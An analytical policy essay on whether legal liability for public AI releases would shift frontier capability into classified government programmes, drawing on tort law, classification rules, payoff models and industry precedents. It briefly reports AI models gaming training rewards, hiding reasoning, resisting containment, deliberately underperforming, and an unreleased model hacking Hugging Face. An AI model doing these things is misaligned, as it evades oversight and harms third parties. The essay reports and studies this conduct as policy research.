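# Whether legal pressure on public AI deployment would move frontier capability into classified programmes

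## The claim and the four ways a model can be deployed

The claim is that if lawsuits and release rules make it costly to offer AI models to the public, the strongest capabilities will move into closed government channels that outsiders cannot inspect. It concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. "Legal pressure" means the expected cost to a developer of the lawsuits, penalties and compliance duties that result from releasing a model. A "closed government channel" is any arrangement that gives officials access to a capability while keeping its details from the public.

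Two recent pieces each make about half of the argument. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the writer worries that liability for serious harm could delay public release without affecting a company's own use of its models. The capability would then stay inside the company rather than move to the government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts a separate classified track for AI development, much like the secret networks the US government runs apart from the internet, but it attributes this to the state's own need rather than to liability.

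### The four links

For the whole claim to hold, four things have to be true in turn:

1. Public deployment becomes legally costly.
2. Developers respond by withholding capability, not by making it safer, insuring it or paying.
3. What they withhold goes to government, not merely into internal use or abandonment.
4. Ordinary oversight does not reach it there.

Because each link depends on the ones before it, modest doubts add up quickly. If, for illustration, each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴).

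The word "because" in the definition of legal pressure excludes burdens that a developer bears whether or not it releases a model, since these give it no reason to hold the model back. For example, a coalition of advocacy groups is suing five AI companies to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A company could not escape that suit just by keeping its models private.

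Even where release does carry the cost, a developer can respond without withholding the model. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks negligence law can push companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it did in computer security, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A developer could also buy insurance, though Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Liability and Insurance Comments* that insurance probably will not work without liability, since a company that never has to pay for harm has little reason to buy it. A rich company might just pay the damages. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, raises the possibility that the threat of tort suits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, which would be bad for the public but would still leave the models on sale.

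If a developer withholds a model from the public, the most obvious alternative is to use it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives two commercial reasons for doing so: a company can use its best models to automate the work of its own AI researchers, and it can deny them to competitors. Neither reason involves litigation or intelligence agencies. According to the paper, OpenAI ran GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. For the capability to reach government, there would also have to be a sale, a request, an order or something similar. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which the government monopolises the computing power needed for frontier training and so effectively bans it elsewhere, without nationalising any company. A product liability suit seems unlikely to lead to that.

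Moving a capability is also different from copying it. If the blog post *The classified frontier* (2026) is right, an OpenAI representative took the weights of o3 (the numbers that make up the trained model) to Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025, for use on a supercomputer on an isolated classified network. OpenAI was selling o3, then its leading reasoning model, to the public at the time, so the public lost nothing when the government gained a copy. The claim would be true only if legal pressure left the government with a capability that the public lacked or got much later.

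In the last link, "ordinary oversight" means the scrutiny that users, researchers, journalists, regulators and courts give a product on the open market. Secret programmes have their own overseers, so the issue is whether those overseers can provide the same scrutiny.

### Who can see, test and sue

How much scrutiny a model gets depends first on how its developer deploys it.

| Kind of deployment | Who can see the model | Who can test it | Who can sue |
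|---|---|---|---|
| Public deployment: offering a model to anyone who signs up or downloads it | Anyone | Anyone, within the terms of use | Users, injured third parties, public authorities |
| Restricted release: offering a model only to selected outside customers | Those customers; everyone else depends on what the developer publishes | The customers, and evaluators whom the developer invites | Customers under their contracts; third parties who can trace a harm to the model |
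| Internal deployment: use of a model only by the company that built it | Employees, perhaps a few invited experts | The company and those it invites | Third parties who can trace a harm to the model; authorities where the law covers internal use |
| Classified deployment: use of a model by government on systems, or for purposes, that are secret by law | Cleared people with a need to know | The agency's own testers and cleared contractors | In practice very few: harm is hard to trace and the evidence may be secret |

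With public deployment, much of the information about a model reaches outsiders without the developer's consent. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as sources. Officials may see models even earlier. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). Such an arrangement can be a closed government channel if the details stay secret, but it is no evidence that capability is leaving the public market, because the models still go on sale afterwards.

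The best-known restricted release began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to offer to the public. According to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company judged the model's hacking abilities too strong for broad release and gave it to chosen technology partners instead, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Outsiders could read what Anthropic wrote about the model but could not check it. A spy agency can also be a customer in a restricted release. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, lost access to a later Anthropic model in June, according to the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. One model can therefore be in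 restricted release and in classified deployment at the same time.

Outsiders have less information about internal deployment. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research. Companies may also let a model run code or start training runs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) discusses the possibility that some models are only ever used inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists questions for developers about basic facts that outsiders lack, such as how much internal models differ in capability from public ones and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

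Keeping a model in-house probably reduces a developer's legal risk a good deal, since there are no customers to injure, but does not eliminate it. *Beware delaying public deployment* bases its point about liability on the premise that internal use "doesn't cause direct harm". That premise now looks too strong. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models were responsible for several serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim of such an incident could sue the developer.

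In classified deployment, the testers work for the user. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memorandum to the US Department of War and the intelligence agencies, recommends that they use their existing test programmes to check, for instance, whether a model deliberately underperforms on tests or tries to subvert oversight. This testing could be thorough, but it would not be external evaluation, which means testing by people who work for neither the developer nor the user. The Department's classified agreements with Google and OpenAI are also not public, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*, although OpenAI has published a blog post about its own.

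### What makes something classified

Most US classification rests on *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) that the order still defines the rules. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can make an original decision to classify. They choose among three levels according to the harm they could reasonably expect from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. They must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also fall into a listed category, and the list is broad enough to cover AI. It includes cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national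 security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Officials may not classify information to hide a breach of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

The condition that most limits the claim is that the information must also belong to the government, come from work by or for the government, or be under its control. A model that a company trains with its own money on its own computers does not meet this condition merely because it is powerful. Officials can classify how they use the model, what they ask it, and what their own tests of it find, as well as a version that a contractor builds for them. A commercial model therefore ordinarily enters a secret programme through a contract, which the company must agree to.

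The exceptions include secrecy orders, which can cover private inventions in patent applications, and the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" doctrine, which treats certain nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, considers whether a model able to produce such information would itself be secret. The answer may depend largely on whether the developer can filter nuclear secrets out of the model's responses. If so, perhaps only the outputs count as secret. Filtering is extremely difficult with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, so the model itself is more likely to fall under the rule.

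Whatever their rank or expertise, a person who wants access to classified information needs a clearance, which is an agency's finding that they are eligible, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. An official must also decide that they require the particular information for a government task, a condition known as "need to know". A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file. Special access programmes put tighter limits on especially sensitive material. An outside evaluator could thus hold a clearance and still never learn that a given model is in use.

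Classification under the order is meant to be temporary. If an official cannot set an earlier end date, it usually lasts ten years and can last up to 25. That may be reasonable for a war plan, but a frontier model will be obsolete long before then, so declassification would help historians more than anyone trying to judge whether the model was safe to use.

### Two rival explanations

If frontier capability appeared in classified programmes and not on the market, legal pressure would be only one possible cause. The state may simply want the capability, in which case its agencies would seek out frontier models even if nobody had sued an AI company. A June 2026 presidential memorandum called for closer partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). By August, a top NSA official wanted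 access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

A capability may also be too dangerous to release. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. They worried about controlling models that game their training rewards, hide their reasoning and resist containment in tests. Some wanted to keep future models internal and others wanted to stop training altogether, neither of which gives the government anything.

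The three explanations predict different things. If legal pressure is the cause, withholding should rise and fall with the risk of being sued, and a law that shielded developers should lead them to put models back on the market. If government demand is the cause, agencies should acquire models while public sales continue. If danger is the cause, developers should withhold models with particular abilities, such as hacking, even when no one is likely to sue, and release them once safeguards improve.

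Legal and safety reasons for restricting a model are harder to separate in real cases, partly because a dangerous model also invites lawsuits. A company's lawyers and safety staff may therefore give the same advice. Officials can also use the law to act on a fear of danger. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, and the company suspended access for all customers. The order was a legal burden on release, but the stated reason was national security. Liability to injured people, the core of the claim, had no visible part in it. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the concern that officials could use export controls and model reviews for purposes other than safety.

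The same problem limits the historical evidence. The US government kept powerful technology secret in cryptography, satellite imaging and inventions under secrecy orders, but liability was not the main reason in any of these fields. The state wanted to read other countries' messages, photograph their territory or keep useful inventions from them. Even *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, which describes cryptography as a commercial technology that the government later tried to control, cites munitions rules and demands for access to keys, not lawsuits. The three cases are therefore weak evidence on whether developers under legal pressure withhold what they build. They are mainly relevant to links 3 and 4, which cover how capability comes into government hands, how long it stays there before others rediscover it, and who manages to inspect it in the meantime.

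## How legal costs change what developers release

Offering a model to the public already exposes a developer to serious legal costs. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against the company in two days, including four on behalf of people allegedly harmed by ChatGPT and a proposed class action over children's data. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states will now consider many of the same claims. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, and 42 states are investigating it, according to the Platformer newsletter's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

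### What the suits are about

The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which bars companies from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. They accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Florida's broader case has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, so the maximum penalty would be $1 billion if a court found 100,000 violations.

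Recent cases against Meta give some idea of what OpenAI might pay. In August, Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion with nearly every state over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). New Mexico separately won $942 million in penalties and other relief. Meta stayed in the market after both cases. It agreed to stronger safety measures as part of the settlement and soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

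These suits give OpenAI little reason to withhold its strongest models, because chatbots far from the frontier can also flatter a vulnerable teenager or give bad medical advice. OpenAI could reduce its exposure more directly by checking users' ages, changing how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and making more modest claims about safety. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies have already changed their policies and practices to prepare for investigations. Character.AI, the defendant in the Kentucky case, had barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, after several families sued it. The ban withdrew the service from one group of users but did not move the technology to the government.

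The legal actions that do concern frontier capability are largely about models that were not on sale. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the experimental model that hacked Hugging Face. Fifteen states had already demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Iowa's suit includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The advocacy groups suing five AI companies also cite the Hugging Face hack in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), and say OpenAI did not discover it until days later.

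Legal costs change what developers release, but mostly for consumer chatbots. This would help show that legal pressure moves frontier capability into classified programmes only if releasing a dangerous capability were much riskier legally than keeping it unreleased.

### How negligence and product liability apply

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already covers frontier developers. Under the ordinary negligence standard, a developer may have to pay if it fails to take reasonable care in developing, storing or releasing a model and someone suffers physical harm or property damage as a result. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give three examples:

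- Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines.
- A user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
- A company releases a model without testing it for misuse or adding good safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

They think the developer could plausibly be liable in all three cases. In the first, the company has not released anything.

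Plaintiffs would find some of these cases hard to win. They must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, and a person whose bank password is stolen may never find out that the thief used AI. They must usually also show the harm was foreseeable. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence may be weaker for hacking or biological weapons, since AI companies publish warnings about such misuse.

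Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took all due care. Courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as storing explosives in a populated area, and frontier development might one day qualify. But courts are reluctant to add to the list, and the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that they are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that strict liability usually ends once a dangerous object leaves the defendant's control. If courts did extend it to AI, it might therefore fall more heavily on a company that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers than on one that has given the weights away. That would encourage companies to release weights rather than move capability into classified programmes.

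Product liability, a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules for defective goods, applies to a model only if the model counts as a product. US courts have usually treated standalone software as a service, according to Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. They have been readier to treat software as a product when it is part of a physical object. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, the first such verdict against a carmaker in the United States. In other cases the company that uses a model may pay instead of the one that built it. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund rules, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

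Most lawsuits settle, and those that reach a final judgment can take years or even decades. The delay reduces a judgment's weight in decisions made today. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a $1 billion judgment due in eight years has a present cost of about $470 million.

### Bills that would change the cost

Congress has considered both increasing and reducing AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many claims over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about how the models work. Neither bill had become law by August 2026. That month, Axios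 described the Take It Down Act, which deals with non-consensual intimate images, as the main federal AI law. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

Legislators also disagree about whether technology companies should owe users a "duty of care". A Senate bill on child safety would require reasonable care in designing features that increase minors' engagement. The House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, without that language. Either bill would mainly affect consumer products.

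Ball (2025) proposes a more direct safe harbour for frontier developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would license private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. A developer that opted in would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Such a law would help test whether fear of tort suits is keeping dangerous capabilities off the market. But Ball would leave consumer protection law unchanged, so it would not have stopped the eight states.

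European law is moving towards more liability. From December 9, 2026, a new EU directive will explicitly treat software as a product, making it easier for people to claim compensation for defects. The EU abandoned a separate proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability*. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies, and it is unclear whether standalone software counts as a product under it.

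The penalties for breaking new transparency rules are small by comparison. California's 2025 law on frontier AI capped them at $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford.

### A simple payoff formula

Whether any of this leads a developer to withhold a model depends on what it earns from release. A simple formula for each kind of deployment is:

**Expected payoff = (revenue × margin) − (probability of harm × damages) − compliance cost**

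"Harm" means an incident the developer would have to pay for, and "damages" includes settlements and legal fees. A company that cared only about money would choose the kind of deployment, or compatible combination of kinds, with the highest payoff. Real companies also care about safety, reputation and relations with government, but the formula shows how large legal costs would need to be to matter on their own.

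A company that left the public market to work only for the government would need contracts far larger than those the Pentagon awarded in 2025 to replace its revenue. Anthropic is a useful example because it has published its accounts. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI AI contracts with ceilings of $200 million each. The values of some later classified agreements are not public, but one would have to pay $68 billion a year, 340 times that ceiling, to replace Anthropic's revenue.

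The relevant margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting only the costs Anthropic could avoid by leaving the market. The company reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, but leaving would not necessarily save it money, because much of its spending would continue, including the cost of computing capacity it has already promised to buy. Its adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, is probably a cautious estimate of the relevant margin. A margin of 50 per cent is purely illustrative.

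Suppose, generously, that the company could earn the full $200 million from classified work every year, at the same margin:

| Margin used | Yearly earnings from current sales | Yearly earnings from classified work | Extra yearly legal cost needed for the switch to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | $10.2 billion | $0.03 billion | About $10.2 billion |
| 50 per cent (illustrative) | $34 billion | $0.1 billion | $33.9 billion |

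At the lower margin, Anthropic would need to expect a settlement as large as Meta's about every 21 months before the switch made financial sense. At the higher margin, it would need to expect almost two a year. Only suits that it could avoid by leaving the market would count, which excludes those over internal tests.

A single catastrophe could cost more than all of these suits, but a court cannot collect more than a company has. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Even if one judgment could take all of that, it would need about a 7 per cent chance of happening each year for the expected loss to outweigh the earnings in the first row. The threshold would be somewhat lower if bankruptcy also cost the owners their future profits. Still, ordinary liability is very unlikely to make a successful frontier developer stop selling to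 the public.

### Withholding one dangerous capability

The result is quite different for a single capability that brings in little money. Suppose a developer has a model with unusually strong hacking skills. It could sell the model with those skills intact to everyone, or block the skills for all but selected customers. The table shows the extra money it might make in a year from the hacking skills alone. All the numbers are invented, including the 50 per cent margin and the $3 billion in damages if something goes badly wrong.

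| Kind of deployment | Revenue × margin | Probability of harm × damages | Compliance cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public deployment | $100m × 50% = $50m | 2% × $3bn = $60m | $5m | −$15m |
| Restricted release | $60m × 50% = $30m | 0.2% × $3bn = $6m | $5m | +$19m |
| Internal deployment | $0 | 0.1% × $3bn = $3m | $1m | −$4m, plus the value to the company's own staff |
| Classified deployment | $40m × 50% = $20m | 0.05% × $3bn = $1.5m | $10m | +$8.5m |

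In this example, legal risk is enough to keep the capability off the public market. Expected damages above $45 million a year would make public release unprofitable, while driving the whole company out of the market would take damages hundreds of times as large. The probability of harm is lowest for classified deployment, partly because contractors can sometimes share the government's legal protections.

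But the best single option is restricted release, which Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos Preview, although it gave safety as its reason. The developer would do better by selling to both selected customers and the government, for a combined payoff of $27.5 million. The government would then have a capability that the public lacked, but many companies would have it too, and some of them could test it.

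The capability would become exclusive to the government only if an agency paid for exclusivity, and legal pressure lowers the price. Under that pressure, the agency would have to raise its yearly payment from $40 million to $78 million to match what the developer could make by selling to other buyers too. With no legal risk, the developer could also sell the capability publicly, and the price of exclusivity would be $130 million. Both prices are well below the $200 million ceiling of the 2025 contracts. Liability could therefore help move one hazardous capability into a closed government channel, but only if an agency wanted to keep others from having it and was willing to pay.

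The example leaves out non-financial orders. Besides seeking penalties, the eight states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. This would restrict development itself, so OpenAI could not comply just by withholding the finished model from the public.

### What happened in other industries

Heavy liability has driven companies out of markets before. In the late 1970s, three US companies made the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents blamed the whooping cough component for brain damage in some children, a link that later research did not support. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the manufacturers faced nine product liability suits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three withdrew.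 The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

Lederle stayed in the market, but raised its price to $11.40 a dose in 1986 and set aside about $8 of that for liability. In a 1994 paper in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, the economist Richard Manning compared the vaccine's price with that of a similar one without the whooping cough component, and attributed most of the difference to litigation. In 1986 Congress created a fund, now financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured people without requiring them to prove that a manufacturer was careless.

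The vaccine case is strong evidence that liability far exceeding revenue can lead companies to withdraw a product. For Anthropic, though, liability of 200 times annual sales would be about $13.6 trillion. The vaccine makers also stopped supplying a product rather than giving the government exclusive use of it.

Light aircraft are a less clear case. US manufacturers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed liability. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which blocks most suits against manufacturers over accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and shipments reached 2,816 in 2000. That recovery made up only about 11 per cent of the earlier decline. A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law, because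 high fuel prices, recessions and a large supply of used planes had also hurt sales, and the economy boomed in the late 1990s.

Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used a better design in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), which tracked aircraft as they passed the 18-year limit on manufacturer liability. Accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they had less chance of compensation. The analogy with AI is limited, because a criminal using a model to hack a bank lacks the strong personal reason to prevent harm that a pilot has. Still, the study suggests that putting more liability on the maker does not always reduce harm.

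The best evidence of liability discouraging innovation comes from medical implants. In the late 1980s, patients began suing DuPont over jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek. DuPont had supplied only a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant, but Vitek went bankrupt and DuPont had the money to pay damages. DuPont won most of the cases at great expense, and then DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suits began. Implant patents fell by about 36 per cent relative to the others. The suppliers' own patents for polymers, the class of materials involved, did not fall significantly.

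The formula would have predicted DuPont's decision, because the company's revenue from implants was tiny compared with its legal defence costs. DuPont kept selling Teflon for other uses. Similarly, a large AI company might stop selling to a risky group of customers, such as security start-ups, but keep selling to everyone else. This might hurt the start-ups more than the company.

However, an earlier study by the same two economists suggests that liability can also encourage innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) compared US states that capped some damages in medical malpractice suits with states that did not, and found that the caps reduced patenting of medical devices by about 14 per cent. This is probably because doctors who face less liability have less reason to buy devices that make treatment safer.

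Both results can be true because liability encourages people to buy and invent safer products when these are an affordable way to reduce the risk, but drives suppliers out when they are not. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found a similar pattern across US manufacturing in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). Research spending rose with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, but fell when they were very high. None of these studies measured whether technology moved into secret programmes, so they support at most the link from legal costs to withdrawal.

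### Paying for safety instead

Many researchers who favour AI liability expect developers to respond by making their models safer. A company that takes precautions is less likely to cause harm, and less likely to lose in court if it does. Kierans and colleagues argue that good safety records bring a commercial advantage for the same reason. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation could substantially reduce a nuclear operator's liability and help it get insurance and finance.

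A company cannot defend itself simply by pointing out that its rivals are equally careless. In a 1932 US case, a court found a tugboat unfit because it had no working radio receiver, even though few tugboats carried one at the time. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that the owners could have saved by hearing the weather forecast. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for leaving out an inexpensive safeguard that no other developer uses.

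Better safeguards could change the result for the hacking capability above. Suppose the developer spent an extra $10 million a year on screening customers and blocking malicious requests. If this reduced the yearly probability of harm from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, public deployment would become the best alternative to restricted release. At 0.2 per cent, the payoff from public deployment would be $29 million. Whether legal pressure leads to safer releases or withdrawal therefore depends heavily on how well safeguards work. They may hardly work for open-weight models, since users can remove them.

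Several companies have responded to trouble with their products by adding safeguards. Haykel describes how Amazon quickly updated Alexa after it told a child to touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. After users persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to offer a $70,000 vehicle for $1, the chatbot quickly went offline and new safeguards against such tricks followed. OpenAI added a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with lawsuits already pending. It may have had other reasons, but it responded to pressure over a very popular product by changing it.

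Insurance can make large but unlikely losses bearable, and an insurer can charge careless companies more, but it may not work for the very worst cases. Anthropic has warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed a similar problem in nuclear power. It caps US nuclear companies' liability for an accident, which allowed them to operate commercially despite a risk they could not fully insure. A cap on AI liability could similarly reduce the incentive to withdraw, though victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it.

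### What a developer loses to its rivals

A developer that withholds a capability also has to consider how its competitors will act. Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 because of lower prices on new models and contractual discounts. Nolan suggests this may reflect price cuts by competitors. Large customers can use models from several companies and move their spending when one falls behind.

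Lost sales could outweigh the legal advantage of withholding even one capability. In the example, restricted release is worth $34 million a year more than public deployment. At a 50 per cent margin, the developer would lose that advantage if withholding the hacking skills cost it $68 million a year in other sales, which is only 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's current yearly revenue. It could easily lose that much if the restrictions made the model worse at ordinary programming. Finding a security flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so a crude block would annoy many legitimate customers.

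In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing for investors as saying that the company will not slow frontier development on its own, and will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. A company with those beliefs has a strong reason to keep using its best models internally, but it also needs revenue from public deployment to pay for the computing power that the research requires.

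Competition would be a weaker constraint if every developer faced the same legal pressure. When a new liability rule applies to all US companies, a company that withholds a risky capability has less reason to worry that a domestic rival will sell it. Companies might all withdraw the capability at about the same time. This is the most plausible way for liability to create a lasting gap between what the government has and what the public can buy.

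The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only some months behind the leading American ones. A US court would have trouble collecting damages from a foreign company with few American assets, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. If American companies withheld a capability, the public might therefore get it from a foreign open-weight model less than a year later, probably with weaker safeguards. Any advantage the government gained would last longer only if foreign developers also held back or American developers pulled further ahead.

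## Which laws stop applying outside public release

The hacking example assumed that a developer faces less legal risk when it sells to the government than when it sells to the public. US law protects government contractors from some lawsuits, but most of these protections fit a general-purpose model badly. A company that keeps a model in-house gets none of them. Its main legal advantage is avoiding regulation, because some duties in the new AI laws begin only when a developer releases a model.

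### The government contractor defence

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards and so would not open against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000. In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the justices ruled by five to four that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

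1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning starts from the government's own immunity from suits over policy judgements, such as how much safety to trade for combat effectiveness. If people could sue contractors over the same judgements, contractors would raise their prices and the government would end up paying anyway. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature in dispute. The third removes a contractor's incentive to keep quiet about risks.

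An AI model bought off the shelf would probably fail the first condition. In the Supreme Court's example, an officer orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open, so the manufacturer gets no protection. An agency that orders a commercial AI model by product name is in much the same position.

A custom contract protects a contractor from state law only for the features that officials specified. The Court imagined an air conditioner contract that set the cooling capacity but not the method of construction. The manufacturer could add a safety feature required by state law and still fulfil the contract, so state law would still apply. Many AI contracts are probably similar. An agency can demand a certain accuracy or response time, but nobody, including the developer, specifies the billions of learned numbers that produce a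 particular answer.

The defence would be much stronger if the agency had ordered the behaviour that caused the harm. Suppose the agency asks for a version of the model that never refuses to write malicious code, and a victim later argues that the model should have refused. The developer could not have both met that duty and fulfilled the contract. But if the model did something that neither the agency nor the developer wanted, it may not have conformed to the specifications, which would defeat the defence under the second condition.

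The warning condition is also limited to dangers the supplier knows about, so a developer that tests its model thoroughly has more to disclose than one that barely tests it.

### Contractors in combat

Some appeals courts went further and blocked nearly all suits against contractors that worked under military command in wartime, even when the contractor had disobeyed its instructions. The Supreme Court rejected that approach by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026).

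The case arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber, a Taliban operative, worked there for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's supervisors had let the man check out tools he did not need, which he used to build the bomb, and on the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour. Hencely sued for negligence under South Carolina law. On April 22, 2026, the justices let his suit go ahead because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor allegedly did.

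Contractors can defend themselves against a lawsuit by showing that they did exactly what the government asked. In a 1940 case, a company that had built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders did not have to pay for the land the dikes washed away. An AI developer might similarly be protected if it ran a model for the military exactly as instructed, but probably not if its staff skipped a required test or switched off monitoring.

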